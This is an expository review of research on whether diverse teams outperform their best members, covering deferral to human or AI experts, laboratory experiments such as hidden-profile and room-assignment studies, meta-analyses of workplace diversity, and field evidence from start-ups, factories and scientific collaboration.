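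Researchers have extended deferral to teams with several experts, where the system has to decide whether to use the AI and, if not, which expert to ask. A team of AI models faces much the same problem when it has to select one member's answer. Either way, the system needs records of how well each member does on different kinds of case, and these are harder to collect for a specialist who sees few patients.

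The records can also go out of date. Ferrario and colleagues point out that one can measure whether a pair achieved synergy only once the truth is known, and that little is known about how stable such results are when the AI changes or the people learn. A hospital that installs a new version of its AI may therefore have to collect new records before it knows which scans to send to the radiologist.

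## Laboratory experiments with human teams

Experimenters can observe whether real people divide work sensibly, recognise a colleague's better idea or give an opinion the weight it deserves, which theory can't settle. They can also assign people to groups at random, so if mixed groups do better than homogeneous ones, the mix itself is probably the cause.

Experimenters can assign teammates but usually not skills, so an apparent effect of skill may partly be due to another trait that skilled people share, such as motivation. Most experiments also pay strangers a small amount to work together for about an hour on puzzles that need no training. They provide little evidence about colleagues who have had months to learn one another's strengths, or about people whose jobs or patients are at stake.

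### Groups and individuals on the same puzzle

In the 2021 room-assignment experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues, 1,200 people first solved five puzzles alone. The experimenters then randomly assigned 828 of them to work alone or in groups of three on five more puzzles, with at most ten minutes for each. They obtained usable data on 196 groups and 234 people working alone. An easy version of the puzzle had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had eighteen students, eight rooms and eighteen rules.

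The experimenters matched each group with three people who had worked separately. They compared the group with one of the three chosen at random, and with the one who had scored highest, been fastest or been most efficient in the first phase. Choosing the best member by earlier results prevents luck during the comparison itself from affecting the choice.

The groups' solutions were better than a random individual's but slightly worse than the highest scorer's. On the most complex version of the task, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual. They achieved synergy only on that version and only in efficiency, defined as score divided by time. On simple versions, they were much less efficient than the best individuals.

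The software recorded the time of every move, so the experimenters could see where groups gained and lost time. On the hardest version, groups reached their best solution sooner than the fastest individuals did. But they then spent longer trying alternatives that were no better and agreeing to submit an answer. These delays were about as long on simple puzzles as on complex ones, while the time saved grew with complexity.

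Groups also tried more solutions and searched more widely, but the best solution they found was no better than that of the highest-scoring individuals. Groups failed to submit their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for those individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest giving one member the power to end the task, and saving the best solution so the group can return to it.

The experiment measures efficiency by elapsed time rather than total labour, so it ignores that three people who finish in five minutes have used fifteen minutes of working time. An employer in a hurry may want the group, but one who pays by the hour may still do better with a single good worker.

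The ability to work in parallel may also matter. Members of these groups could move different students at the same time. In the video experiment by Nederhand and colleagues, one member shared a screen for the whole group, which made it harder to divide the work. Those groups did worse than individuals on the complex version, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That version had only eight students and eight rules.

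### Which members make a better group

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, used the same 196 groups to ask which members make a group successful. They measured four attributes:

- Skill level was the members' average score on two moderately complex puzzles that they had solved alone.
- Skill diversity was how much those scores varied within the group.
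- Social perceptiveness was the members' average score on a test with 36 photographs of eyes, in which people choose the word that best describes the emotion.
- Cognitive-style diversity was whether a group contained both "optimizers", who first give every student their favourite room and then fix conflicts, and "resolvers", who deal with the conflicts first.

Groups whose average skill was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.40 standard deviations higher. The corresponding figures were 0.16 for skill diversity and 0.13 for social perceptiveness. Mixing cognitive styles had no detectable effect on scores, and none of the four attributes clearly affected speed or efficiency.

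To see how useful this would be to a manager, Almaatouq and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the scores of groups whose data had not been used to fit them. A simple model using attributes from the literature explained 24% of the variation. They then tried 100 models that were more elaborate, with 19 measurements including age, gender and earlier performance. These explained 36% on average and 45% at best, so most of the variation remained unexplained even for a ten-minute puzzle under controlled conditions.

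They also shuffled one attribute at a time among the groups to see how much the predictions worsened. By this measure, average skill was more important than all the other attributes combined. It was about five times as important as skill diversity and nearly twelve times as important as social perceptiveness.

This is evidence against reading Hong and Page's model as a general rule that diversity beats ability, because the room puzzle, like their ring, has many solutions at which a searcher can get stuck. But it is a weak test of complementary skills. "Skill diversity" here means differences in level on a single puzzle, not differences in kind. It may have helped because, when two groups have the same average skill, the more uneven group has a stronger best member. The two cognitive styles do differ in kind, but an optimizer could easily try the other approach during the task, while a programmer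 could not learn medicine in that time.

Groups that sent more chat messages took longer without scoring higher, while groups whose members alternated their moves finished faster. The experimenters didn't control how much people talked or took turns, so these habits may result from a group's difficulties rather than cause them.

### Groups that match or beat their best member

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades studying problems on which groups do well. In one of them, the experimenters secretly assign ten letters to the digits 0 to 9, and participants have to work out the code. On each turn they propose a sum in letters and receive the answer in letters. If A + B = A, for example, B must be 0. Participants then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right.

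In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin and colleagues reported that groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of individuals to work out which digit from 0 to 9 each of ten letters stood for. Pairs did worse than these groups, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The groups of three or more also proposed more complex sums, which can reveal more. For example, adding all ten letters must give 45, so the two letters in the answer stand for 4 and 5.

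The task suits groups because members can prove their ideas to one another. They can all see that B must be 0 without knowing who is best at the puzzle. Laughlin summed up this pattern as "truth wins", meaning that once one member finds the answer, the others accept it. If members notice different clues, the group can use all of them.

On some logical problems, groups do no better than their best member. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, had groups of four infer a rule from examples. The groups matched the second-best of four individuals at finding correct hypotheses and the best individual at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence had already ruled out, so colleagues were apparently more useful for catching mistakes than for finding the answer.

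When team members can't prove their answers, they have to judge how much to trust one another. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied this with pairs who looked for a faint visual signal. Each person saw two brief displays of six striped patches and said which display contained a patch with slightly different contrast. If they disagreed, they talked and made a joint decision.

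Pairs with similar visual sensitivity did better than their better member did alone, even without feedback on their earlier answers, but pairs with very different sensitivities did worse. The experimenters created some of the unequal pairs by secretly adding visual noise to one person's screen, so the difference in sensitivity itself probably caused the worse performance.

Bahrami and colleagues explained the results with a model in which people tell each other how confident they are, and the pair follows whichever side has more confidence behind it. If the two people's sensitivities are s1 and s2, and their errors are independent, this gives

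pair's sensitivity = (s1 + s2) / √2.

The pair beats its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the better member's. This agrees with the threshold of 0.4 that *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* gives for the experiment. With sensitivities of 2 and 1.5, the pair reaches 2.47, almost the 2.50 that the two-judge formula gives for perfect pooling. With sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, perfect pooling would give 2.06, but the pair reaches only 1.77. The pair falls short because it treats both people's confidence as equally informative, when it should give more weight to that of the person who sees better.

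Discussion may still be better than always following the more confident person. In a follow-up, *Does interaction matter?*, people privately recorded their answer and their confidence before any joint decision, so the researchers could calculate how that rule would have performed. It worked well for people of similar reliability but much worse than discussion for people of unequal reliability. Discussion reduced the problem of unequal reliability but did not remove it.

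However, talking takes time. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) reports experiments in which people classified wildlife photographs from a national park in Mozambique, alone or in pairs, after receiving different amounts of training. Pairs mostly did no better than individuals, and the loss of speed outweighed the help of a partner, even an expertly trained one. A well-trained partner did improve accuracy on the most complex classifications, so consulting a specialist may be worth the time only on the hardest cases.

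### Why teams waste what only one member knows

A team can also fail when its members are equally able and each knows something the others don't. Suppose the physician, the statistician and the programmer have to choose a hospital to test their diagnostic tool in. Hospital A has six advantages, but each member knows only two of them. Hospital B has three, and everyone knows all three.

| | Advantages of A they know | Advantages of B they know |
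|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2 | 3 |
| Statistician | 2 others | the same 3 |
| Programmer | 2 others | the same 3 |
| Team as a whole | 6 | 3 |

All three team members arrive at the meeting preferring B, although A is better if the advantages are equally important. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can see which option is best until the team pools its information.

Discussion doesn't reliably reveal that hospital A has more advantages than hospital B. Suppose each of the three members mentions any given fact they know with a probability of 40%. An advantage that only one member knows comes up 40% of the time, but one that all three know comes up 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. On average, the group will hear 2.4 of A's six advantages, each known to only one member, and 2.35 of B's three, which all three members know. The hospitals will seem about equally good, and everyone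 already prefers B.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this design in 1985. They had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate was chosen by 83% of groups when every member had read all the information, but by only about a fifth when the experimenters distributed the same information among the members so that it formed a hidden profile.

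In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They mentioned far more of the information everyone knew than of what only one member knew, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups that brought up more of their unique information made better decisions. Whether groups met in person or communicated by computer made no difference to either result.

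Getting people to talk more may not be enough, because they judge new facts in light of the opinions they already hold. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt showed in 2003 that even individuals who received all the information often stuck with a wrong first choice. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups did better if their members favoured different candidates at the start, even when nobody favoured the best one. Members who disagree at first have a reason to explain their views, which is an argument for cognitive diversity even if none of them is right.

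Experimenters design hidden profiles so that the shared information is misleading. Shared information is probably misleading less often in real decisions, so real teams are unlikely to fail as badly as these groups do. But the problem is most serious for teams chosen for their complementary knowledge, because a homogeneous team has little unique information to overlook.

### Knowing who knows what

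One remedy is to make sure members know who knows what. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for a shared system in which people remember different things and know whom to ask about the rest. In a couple, for example, one partner may remember birthdays while the other remembers when the car needs servicing.

In 1995, Stasser and colleagues asked groups to solve a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. When the experimenters told the whole group who knew most about which suspect, members discussed more of their unique clues and were more likely to identify the murderer. Telling each person privately about their own expertise didn't have this effect.

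In an experiment by Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote, also from 1995, students learned to assemble a radio from a kit. Some trained in the groups of three they would later work in, and others trained alone. A week later, all of them built the radio in groups without instructions. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes, though they were no faster. Judges who watched recordings found that members of these groups specialised more in remembering different parts of the job, coordinated better and trusted one another's knowledge more. These differences statistically accounted for the better results.

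People who train together might also do better because they like each other more or communicate better. Moreland and colleagues examined these explanations in later experiments. When they moved people to a different group after training, the benefit disappeared. When people who had trained alone received written information about their teammates' skills, they did about as well as groups that had trained together. So the benefit came largely from knowing who was good at what, and a manager can give a new team this information on its first day.

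The students all had the same kit and instructions, so their specialisation developed during training. That fits Becker and Murphy's view that dividing the work can create differences between workers. Specialists from different professions differ more from the start, but they may find it harder to judge a colleague's skill in a field they don't know.

A team can also learn to look for its experts. In *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (2014), 333 students ranked fifteen items by importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. Groups were more likely to outperform their best member when the experimenters used an analogy to prompt them to identify that person than when they chose their own way of deciding.

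### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute partly to general intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether the same is true of groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variation in the first study.

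This factor predicted how well a group later did at a more complex task, such as playing draughts against a computer, better than the members' own intelligence did. It was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence in the group. It was higher in groups whose members scored better on the eyes test, in groups whose members took more equal turns speaking, and in groups with more women. Women's higher scores on the eyes test largely explained the last of these links.

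Two papers from 2017 cast doubt on these findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from the original and later studies and found little support for a single general factor. They suggested that some of the correlation between tasks could come from groups that made little effort on any of them. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from having more women or more equal turn-taking.

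Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor that predicted performance on other tasks, and concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill. With a sample this large, the factor is hard to dismiss as an accident of one dataset. Its cause is still unclear, since groups may work together well partly because their members are skilled.

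The room-assignment experiment seems to support the critics, since skill mattered much more than social perceptiveness. But it measured skill on the same puzzle that the groups later solved, whereas Woolley and colleagues measured general intelligence and looked at many tasks. Both sides could be right. A manager who can test people on the job itself should rely on that test, while social perceptiveness may be more useful for a team whose future tasks are unknown.

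Collective intelligence is also different from synergy, because the factor compares groups with other groups. A group can have a high score and still do worse than its best member would alone. A high-scoring group also may not do well on every task. *The Task Space* cites a review of 21 studies that found collective intelligence only on well-structured tasks, where members had a reliable procedure for reaching a solution and could either verify an answer or choose among several options.

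### Mixing cognitive styles

Cognitive styles are people's habitual ways of taking in and organising information. Some people think mostly in words, some in detailed pictures of objects, and others in spatial relations.

In a 2019 study of 98 teams, Ishani Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues found that collective intelligence peaked when members' cognitive styles were moderately diverse. One explanation is that very similar members add little to one another's thinking, while very different ones struggle to understand each other. However, 98 teams is a small sample for establishing the shape of a curve. Teams with higher collective intelligence also learned faster over ten rounds of a game in which members had to coordinate without talking.

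In an earlier experiment, Aggarwal and Woolley (2013) had 64 teams build a structure and found that teams with more varied styles were less likely to agree on a strategy, which led to more errors. On a task that requires careful execution of one plan, these errors can outweigh the benefit of having several ways to see the problem.

The room-assignment experiment found no effect of cognitive style, but that doesn't rule out such a curve. It sorted people into just two types, so each group was either uniform or mixed, and the experiment could not show whether moderately diverse groups did better than very diverse ones. The experiments also measured different things as "style", including whether someone thinks in pictures and whether they deal with conflicts first. Only the second of these is directly about the puzzle.

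### When groups beat individuals across many tasks

Groups usually beat their best member in letters-to-numbers studies, but in hidden-profile studies they tend to fail to use information their members have. Most experiments use one task, so it is hard to tell whether their results conflict or apply to different kinds of work. The experiment in *The Task Space* addresses this by testing twenty tasks under the same conditions. It compared 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six with 193 people who worked alone, producing 5,972 observations.

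Depending on the conditions, groups' results ranged from 60% better than the best individual's to about three times worse. Groups beat their best member in only five of the twenty tasks. They did especially well at unscrambling words, and badly at moral reasoning and a game of hitting moles as they popped up. Greater complexity helped small groups relative to an average individual on the room puzzle, but it reduced the groups' advantage in the mole game. The finding that groups are better suited to complex tasks therefore doesn't hold for every kind of task.

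The researchers then tried to predict these differences. They had crowdworkers rate tasks on features such as whether the answer is provably correct and whether members can work on separate parts. They fitted a statistical model to fifteen of the tasks and used it to predict group advantage, the group's score divided by an individual's, on the other five. The model's typical error was 0.28 when predicting advantage over the best individual and 0.58 when predicting advantage over an average individual. A model that used McGrath's traditional task types had errors of 0.37 and 0.77, which was no better than predicting the average result for every task.

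An error of 0.28 is still large when the range is about 0.3 to 1.6, and five new tasks are a small test. But the strongest predictors of group advantage fit the other experiments. The best predictor was whether people can demonstrate that an answer is correct, as they can in Laughlin's problems. Groups also did better when they could divide the task into parts, and worse when they were unsure whether a solution would work. The researchers chose the tasks but didn't vary these features one at a time, so some features may predict group advantage only because they tend to occur with others.

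The second-best predictor was whether a task requires creative ideas. This seems to contradict many earlier studies, in which people had fewer ideas in a group than working separately. But those studies usually compared the group with the pooled ideas of everyone who had worked alone, after removing duplicates, while this one compared the group with a single person. When the task was to think of ways to categorise foods, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. That counts as synergy, but three people working separately could produce up to three times as many ideas as the best individual if each matched that person's number and no two had the same idea.

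## Studies of human teams at work

Experiments with strangers don't show how differences affect teams that work together for months on a real job. Wallrich and colleagues searched in 13 languages for studies of this question and found 615 reports, with 2,638 correlations between team diversity and performance. A journal accepted the plan for their meta-analysis before they collected the data (a registered report), so they had less room to choose methods that suited the results.

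Every kind of diversity had a positive but tiny average correlation with performance. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in performance associated with diversity.

| Kind of diversity | Number of correlations | Average correlation | Share of variation in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | 0.02% |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | 0.04% |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | 0.18% |
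| All | 2,638 | 0.024 | 0.06% |

All of these correlations are well below 0.1, the smallest that Wallrich and colleagues treat as substantial. Even a correlation of 0.1, which explains 1% of the variation, would be little help to a manager. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, it means that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better 53% of the time. With a correlation of 0.024, the figure is 51%.

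But the correlations vary a lot. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true values lie between −0.17 and 0.22. If the true values follow a bell curve, about three in ten are above 0.1, two in ten are below −0.1, and the other half are closer to zero. Diversity therefore often goes with clearly better or worse performance, and researchers have tried to find out when each happens.

### When the correlation is larger

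Diversity is most consistently linked to better team performance in creative work. The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, compared with 0.020 for other teams, and 0.056 for measures of creativity and innovation, compared with 0.020 for other outcomes. Cognitive and job-related diversity were more positively linked to performance on complex tasks than on simple ones, but demographic diversity was not. The average correlation stayed below 0.1 under all of these conditions.

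Wallrich and colleagues used "complex" in an unusual sense, rating tasks by how much education or professional expertise they required. Professional sports teams therefore counted as doing highly complex work. The researchers had first tried Wood's definition, which concerns how many parts a task has and how they fit together, but found it too ambiguous to apply consistently. As a result, their finding doesn't test whether diversity helps more when the parts of a task depend on one another.

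The meta-analysis separately tested interdependence, meaning how closely members have to work together, and found that it made no detectable difference. How long a team had existed made no detectable difference either. The meta-analysis could not test the effects of members feeling safe to speak up or of the organisation valuing diversity, because too few studies had recorded either.

Only 1.7% of the variation in the correlations was between samples of teams, while 91.7% was between correlations from the same sample. The same teams can therefore show a positive correlation for one attribute or outcome and a negative one for another. This limits how much a fixed feature of the setting, such as the industry, can explain on its own.

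### Earlier meta-analyses

Joshi and Roh (2009), in *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, combined 39 studies of 8,757 teams in organisations. Suzanne Bell and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 92 studies in 2011, and Hans van Dijk and colleagues published one of 146 studies in 2012. Triana, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Team Deep‐Level Diversity and Team Performance*, used 94 papers on 24,425 teams to study differences in personality, values and culture. The table gives the average correlations with performance.

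| Meta-analysis | Job-related differences | Demographic differences | Deep-level differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and Roh | 0.04 | −0.03 | not covered |
| Bell and colleagues | positive for professional function, at most 0.1 | negative for gender and ethnicity, no stronger than −0.1 | not covered |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | 0.05 | −0.02, not significant | −0.01, not significant |
| Triana and colleagues | not covered | not covered | −0.01, not significant |
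| Wallrich and colleagues | 0.042 | 0.014 | near zero for values, inconclusive for personality |

Meta-analyses of team diversity consistently find that its average correlation with performance is small, and that differences in work background correlate more positively with performance than demographic differences do. Several also found a stronger link for creative work. In a 2010 meta-analysis by Günter Stahl and colleagues, cultural diversity had a correlation of 0.16 with creativity and −0.02 with performance in general. Bell and colleagues found the strongest benefits in product design and development teams.

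The results differ more for diversity in professional function, such as marketing or engineering. Joshi and Roh put its correlation with performance at 0.13, based on 20 correlations, whereas Wallrich and colleagues found that it was reliably below 0.1. One likely reason is that Wallrich and colleagues also included correlations that studies had reported only in passing, which were weaker on average than those that studies had set out to test. Another is that 43% of their data came from top management teams, whose performance is often measured by the profits of the whole company. Those profits depend on much besides who is on the team, and the average correlation for such financial results was only 0.011.

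Joshi and Roh also found that the correlation between job-related diversity and performance rose with interdependence, from −0.03 in teams with low interdependence to 0.04 with moderate and 0.10 with high. This would be expected if members had to combine their knowledge to benefit from it. However, the low group contained only five correlations, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Joshi and Roh also counted each team once for every attribute its study measured, which turned 8,757 teams into 29,608 in the main analysis and makes the results look more precise than they are. Wallrich and colleagues' finding of no difference by interdependence deserves more weight because they used far more data and allowed for such repetition, but it doesn't rule out a small difference.

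### Why the average is so small

These studies may find weak correlations because differences between members matter little in most teams. In the room-assignment experiment, members' average skill mattered much more than how varied they were. But the correlations could be weak for several other reasons, even if complementary skills matter a lot.

One is that they rarely measure complementary skills. The most common measure, the Blau index, accounts for 36% of the correlations that Wallrich and colleagues collected. It is

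1 − the sum of the squared shares of each category.

A team of one physician, one statistician, one programmer and one designer scores 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75 on Blau's index. A team of one physician, one cellist, one chef and one geologist also scores 0.75, although it lacks most of the skills needed to build a diagnostic tool. The index doesn't take the task into account, and it treats every pair of professions as equally different.

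A poor measure can make a strong relationship look weak. Suppose a team's performance correlates at 0.3 with the share of the necessary skills it has, but the index correlates at only 0.2 with that share. If the index has no other connection with performance, it correlates with performance at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

If this is the explanation, attributes closer to the work should correlate more strongly with team performance. Job-related diversity does have the highest average correlation, but the advantage disappears without people's opinions of how well a team did. With objective measures only, the averages are 0.025 for demographic, 0.020 for cognitive and 0.025 for job-related diversity. Some of the apparent benefit of mixing professions may therefore come from people's belief that it helps.

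The label "cognitive diversity" is also misleading. About 32% of the correlations under that heading concern how much education members have, and another 28% concern which degrees they hold. The first is mostly a difference in level, so a team of one person with a doctorate and five school-leavers counts as cognitively diverse whether or not its members know different things.

### Variety, separation and disparity in the same average

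Harrison and Klein's distinction between these three types of difference also affects the choice of formula. Suppose three members of a team have just joined the company and the other three have been there for 20 years. In a second team, the members have been there for 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 years. The second team has more variety but a lower standard deviation, 6.8 years compared with 10. This is because the standard deviation measures separation, which is highest when a team is split evenly between the two extremes.

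Wallrich and colleagues found that researchers often cited Harrison and Klein and then used a measure of separation to test a claim about variety. If variety helps and separation hurts, mixing them up would pull the average towards zero. The evidence that this happened is only suggestive. Across all the data, the type of measure made no difference, but this was a weak test because researchers nearly always used the same type for a given attribute. For length of service, one of the few attributes measured both ways, the average correlation was 0.092 with measures of variety and 0.027 with measures of separation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

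Disparity is less of a problem in this meta-analysis because Wallrich and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at differences in status, authority or pay. They couldn't remove it completely, as the example of education level shows.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

Daan van Knippenberg, Carsten De Dreu and Astrid Homan proposed the most influential account of how diversity can help and harm the same team. In their categorization-elaboration model (2004), a team benefits from its differences when members exchange information, think about it, respond to one another and combine what they have learnt (elaboration). Members may also sort their colleagues into "us" and "them" (categorization). If this leads to bias or hostility, they listen less, which reduces elaboration.

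In the model, the same difference between members can help or hurt a team. A programmer's training gives a medical team knowledge it lacks, but it may also lead the physicians to see the programmer as an outsider and ignore them. Two teams with the same mix of backgrounds can therefore perform very differently.

Triana and colleagues found that teams with more deep-level diversity had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worked together less well (−0.13), yet performed about as well as other teams. Some benefit of diversity may have offset the friction, but the result doesn't prove this, because such weak links with conflict and cooperation would have little effect on performance anyway. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, using data on 38,304 teams, likewise found more social categorization in demographically diverse teams.

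Opposite effects in different teams can also cancel out in an average. Joshi and Roh found that gender diversity was associated with worse performance in male-dominated occupations (−0.09) and better performance in more balanced ones (0.11), but the overall average was −0.02.

The model is hard to test because few researchers have measured what it describes. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (2025) found that researchers widely accept the idea of two interacting processes but often define and measure them in ways that don't match the model. Without good measures of both elaboration and bias in the same teams, researchers can't distinguish a team whose large gains and losses cancel out from one in which differences have no effect.

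### Teams that nobody formed at random

Managers choose who works with whom, and this can distort the correlation between a team's diversity and its performance in either direction. They may give the hardest problems to mixed teams, which would make diversity look harmful, or successful teams may attract unusual recruits, which would make it look helpful. If managers give most teams roughly the right mix of skills, the remaining differences in mix will have little to do with performance, even though the wrong mix would badly harm it.

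The few experiments in Wallrich and colleagues' data gave similar results to the other studies, but most took place in artificial settings, and field experiments are more informative. For *Ability Dispersion and Team Performance* (2014), Hoogendoorn, Parker and van Praag assigned 573 students at a college in Amsterdam to 49 companies of about twelve people each. The students sold shares, chose and marketed a product, and closed the company after a year. The companies were real and paid tax. Students could vote to dismiss a colleague who did no work, and a dismissed student lost a fifth of that year's credits.

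The students took a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning. Hoogendoorn and colleagues divided each class into quarters by score and combined the quarters into two teams. Some classes had one team from the top half and one from the bottom half. In others, the top and bottom quarters formed one team and the middle two formed the other. They measured the spread of ability within each team by the coefficient of variation of its scores, which is the standard deviation divided by the average.

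| Spread of ability | Teams | Average sales | Average profit | Teams that made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 12 | €714 | −€94 | 42% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 24 | €1,140 | €115 | 63% |
| Above 0.30 | 13 | €636 | −€37 | 62% |

Wallrich and colleagues cite the experiment as a clear case in which diversity helps, but profits were highest at a spread of about 0.25, slightly above the average of 0.22, and fell when the spread was larger. A straight-line correlation would miss most of a pattern like this. Of the 534 English-language reports in the meta-analysis, only 33 tested for a curve, and only one of those properly checked that performance fell after the peak instead of levelling off.

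The evidence that the start-ups' profits rose with the spread is stronger than the evidence that they fell when the spread was large. Teams with a large spread were about as likely to make a profit as those in the middle group. One company in the middle group made €1,619, and without it the group's average profit would have been about €50. Hoogendoorn and colleagues still found the curve for profits when they used methods less sensitive to outliers, but not the curve for sales. Forty-nine companies are too few to locate the best spread precisely.

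They suggest that students of similar ability formed small groups within each company, and that these groups took on different tasks. Some spread in ability would then prevent crowding on the same task, while too much would leave too many people on tasks of little value. They developed this model to explain the result, so the result can't also confirm it. The experiment varied how well students did on a single test, not what they knew, so it provides little evidence about complementary skills. The version published in 2017, *Smart or Diverse Start-up Teams?*, adds that a team's average ability was unrelated to its performance. This may be because solving abstract patterns, unlike the test in the room-assignment experiment, is very different from the job itself.

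### Factories and other workplaces

*Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) studied experienced workers at a garment factory that spent three years moving from paying each worker for their own output to paying teams for their joint output. Productivity rose by 14% on average, with the largest gains in the first teams. Many of the best workers joined teams early, even though some of them earned less as a result.

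Because the plant had recorded what each person produced alone, the researchers could compare teams with the same average ability. Those with a wider range of abilities produced more. Hamilton and colleagues think fast workers taught slower ones or pressed them to work harder. Kremer's O-ring model would predict the opposite, but a worker who sews slowly only delays the team and can learn from a colleague.

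These workers weren't randomly assigned to teams, so teams with a wider range of ability may also have differed in other ways. *Diversity and Productivity in Production Teams* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2012), a later analysis of the same plant, examined ability and ethnicity separately. Teams with larger differences in ability again tended to produce more. Teams made up entirely of Hispanic workers were more productive than ethnically mixed teams with the same abilities, but among mixed teams, being slightly more or less mixed made no such difference. This might be because a shared language makes communication easier, and one member who doesn't speak it is enough to remove that advantage.

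Hjort's study of another workplace, *Ethnic Divisions and Production in Firms*, provides better evidence of the harm that social divisions can do. At a Kenyan flower plant, one worker supplied flowers to two others, who tied them into bunches. The plant rotated people between positions almost at random. Suppliers gave fewer flowers to colleagues from a rival ethnic group, even though this lowered their own pay. The plant later began paying the two bunchers for their combined output, so a supplier could no longer raise one buncher's pay above the other's. Output then rose in teams where only one buncher came from the rival group.

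Workers' different backgrounds offer no obvious benefit in tying flowers, so the plant could only lose from divisions between them. But specialised skills don't necessarily make up for such losses. Lyons found that teamwork between people of different nationalities did more harm among workers with specialised skills. They probably had more to explain to one another, which made communication problems more harmful.

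### Why scientists work in larger teams

Science is the best-documented kind of work in which people need one another's knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009) that scientific progress pushes people to specialise. Newcomers have to learn what their predecessors discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge grows, they must either study longer or master a narrower part of the field, and those who specialise need colleagues who know the rest.

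Jones tested this with US patents. More recent inventors were older at their first patent, moved between fields less often and worked in larger teams. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge were also more specialised and had more co-inventors, but were hardly any older at their first patent. In Jones's model, the ages are similar because people would avoid a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so those who enter a demanding field learn a smaller part of it.

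Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi documented the growth of teams in 2007, using 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average number of authors per paper in science and engineering rose from 1.9 to 3.5 between 1955 and 2000. In the social sciences, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 18% to 52%. The citation advantage of team papers also grew. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000.

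Growing knowledge is only one possible reason that teams grew. Communication also became cheaper, equipment became more expensive, and laboratories may have become more generous with authorship. Teams grew even in fields without large equipment, such as mathematics, which is consistent with both Jones's argument and cheaper communication.

The lead in citations doesn't establish synergy either, because it is measured against other people who worked alone, not against the teams' own best members. If a team of four receives 2.1 times as many citations as a single author, it receives about half as many per person. Teams may also be cited more because they have more colleagues who know their work, or because promising projects attract more collaborators.

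Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) dealt with some of these problems by following the same people across 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They estimated each person's usual impact and compared their work alone with their work in different teams. Teams still had a substantial advantage, but it shrank when members differed more in their individual impact. A team's result was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' impact, which is pulled towards the lower values. For two people with scores of 10 and 2, the ordinary average is 6 but the harmonic mean is 3.3. Differences in individual impact therefore seem to hurt research teams, unlike the teams in the garment factory. This is closer to what the O-ring model predicts.

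### Teams from several disciplines

The evidence on differences in kind is more mixed. Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined the combinations of journals cited in 17.9 million papers. The papers most likely to become highly cited drew mainly on familiar combinations and added a few unusual ones. Teams were 38% more likely than single authors to produce this mixture. The mixture may come from one person who knows the field well and another who brings in something from outside it, although a single well-read author can also do both.

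Combining disciplines takes extra work. Erin Leahey and colleagues (2017) studied almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles. Scientists whose work crossed more disciplines received more citations but published less. Jonathon Cummings and colleagues (2013) followed 549 research groups and compared their output before a project with their output five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less when the group included more disciplines or institutions. This is what Becker and Murphy's model predicts if specialists from distant fields are harder to coordinate.

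Publication records also leave out most of the failures. Work across disciplines might look successful partly because only its best examples are published, or unsuccessful because journals reject good ones. In 2025 Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy studied about 129,000 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals, including rejected ones. Manuscripts that cited literature from more disciplines were slightly more likely to be accepted, while those whose topics spanned more disciplines were slightly less likely. Studies of published papers therefore use a sample already filtered by editors and reviewers, and the direction of the bias depends on how one defines interdisciplinary work.

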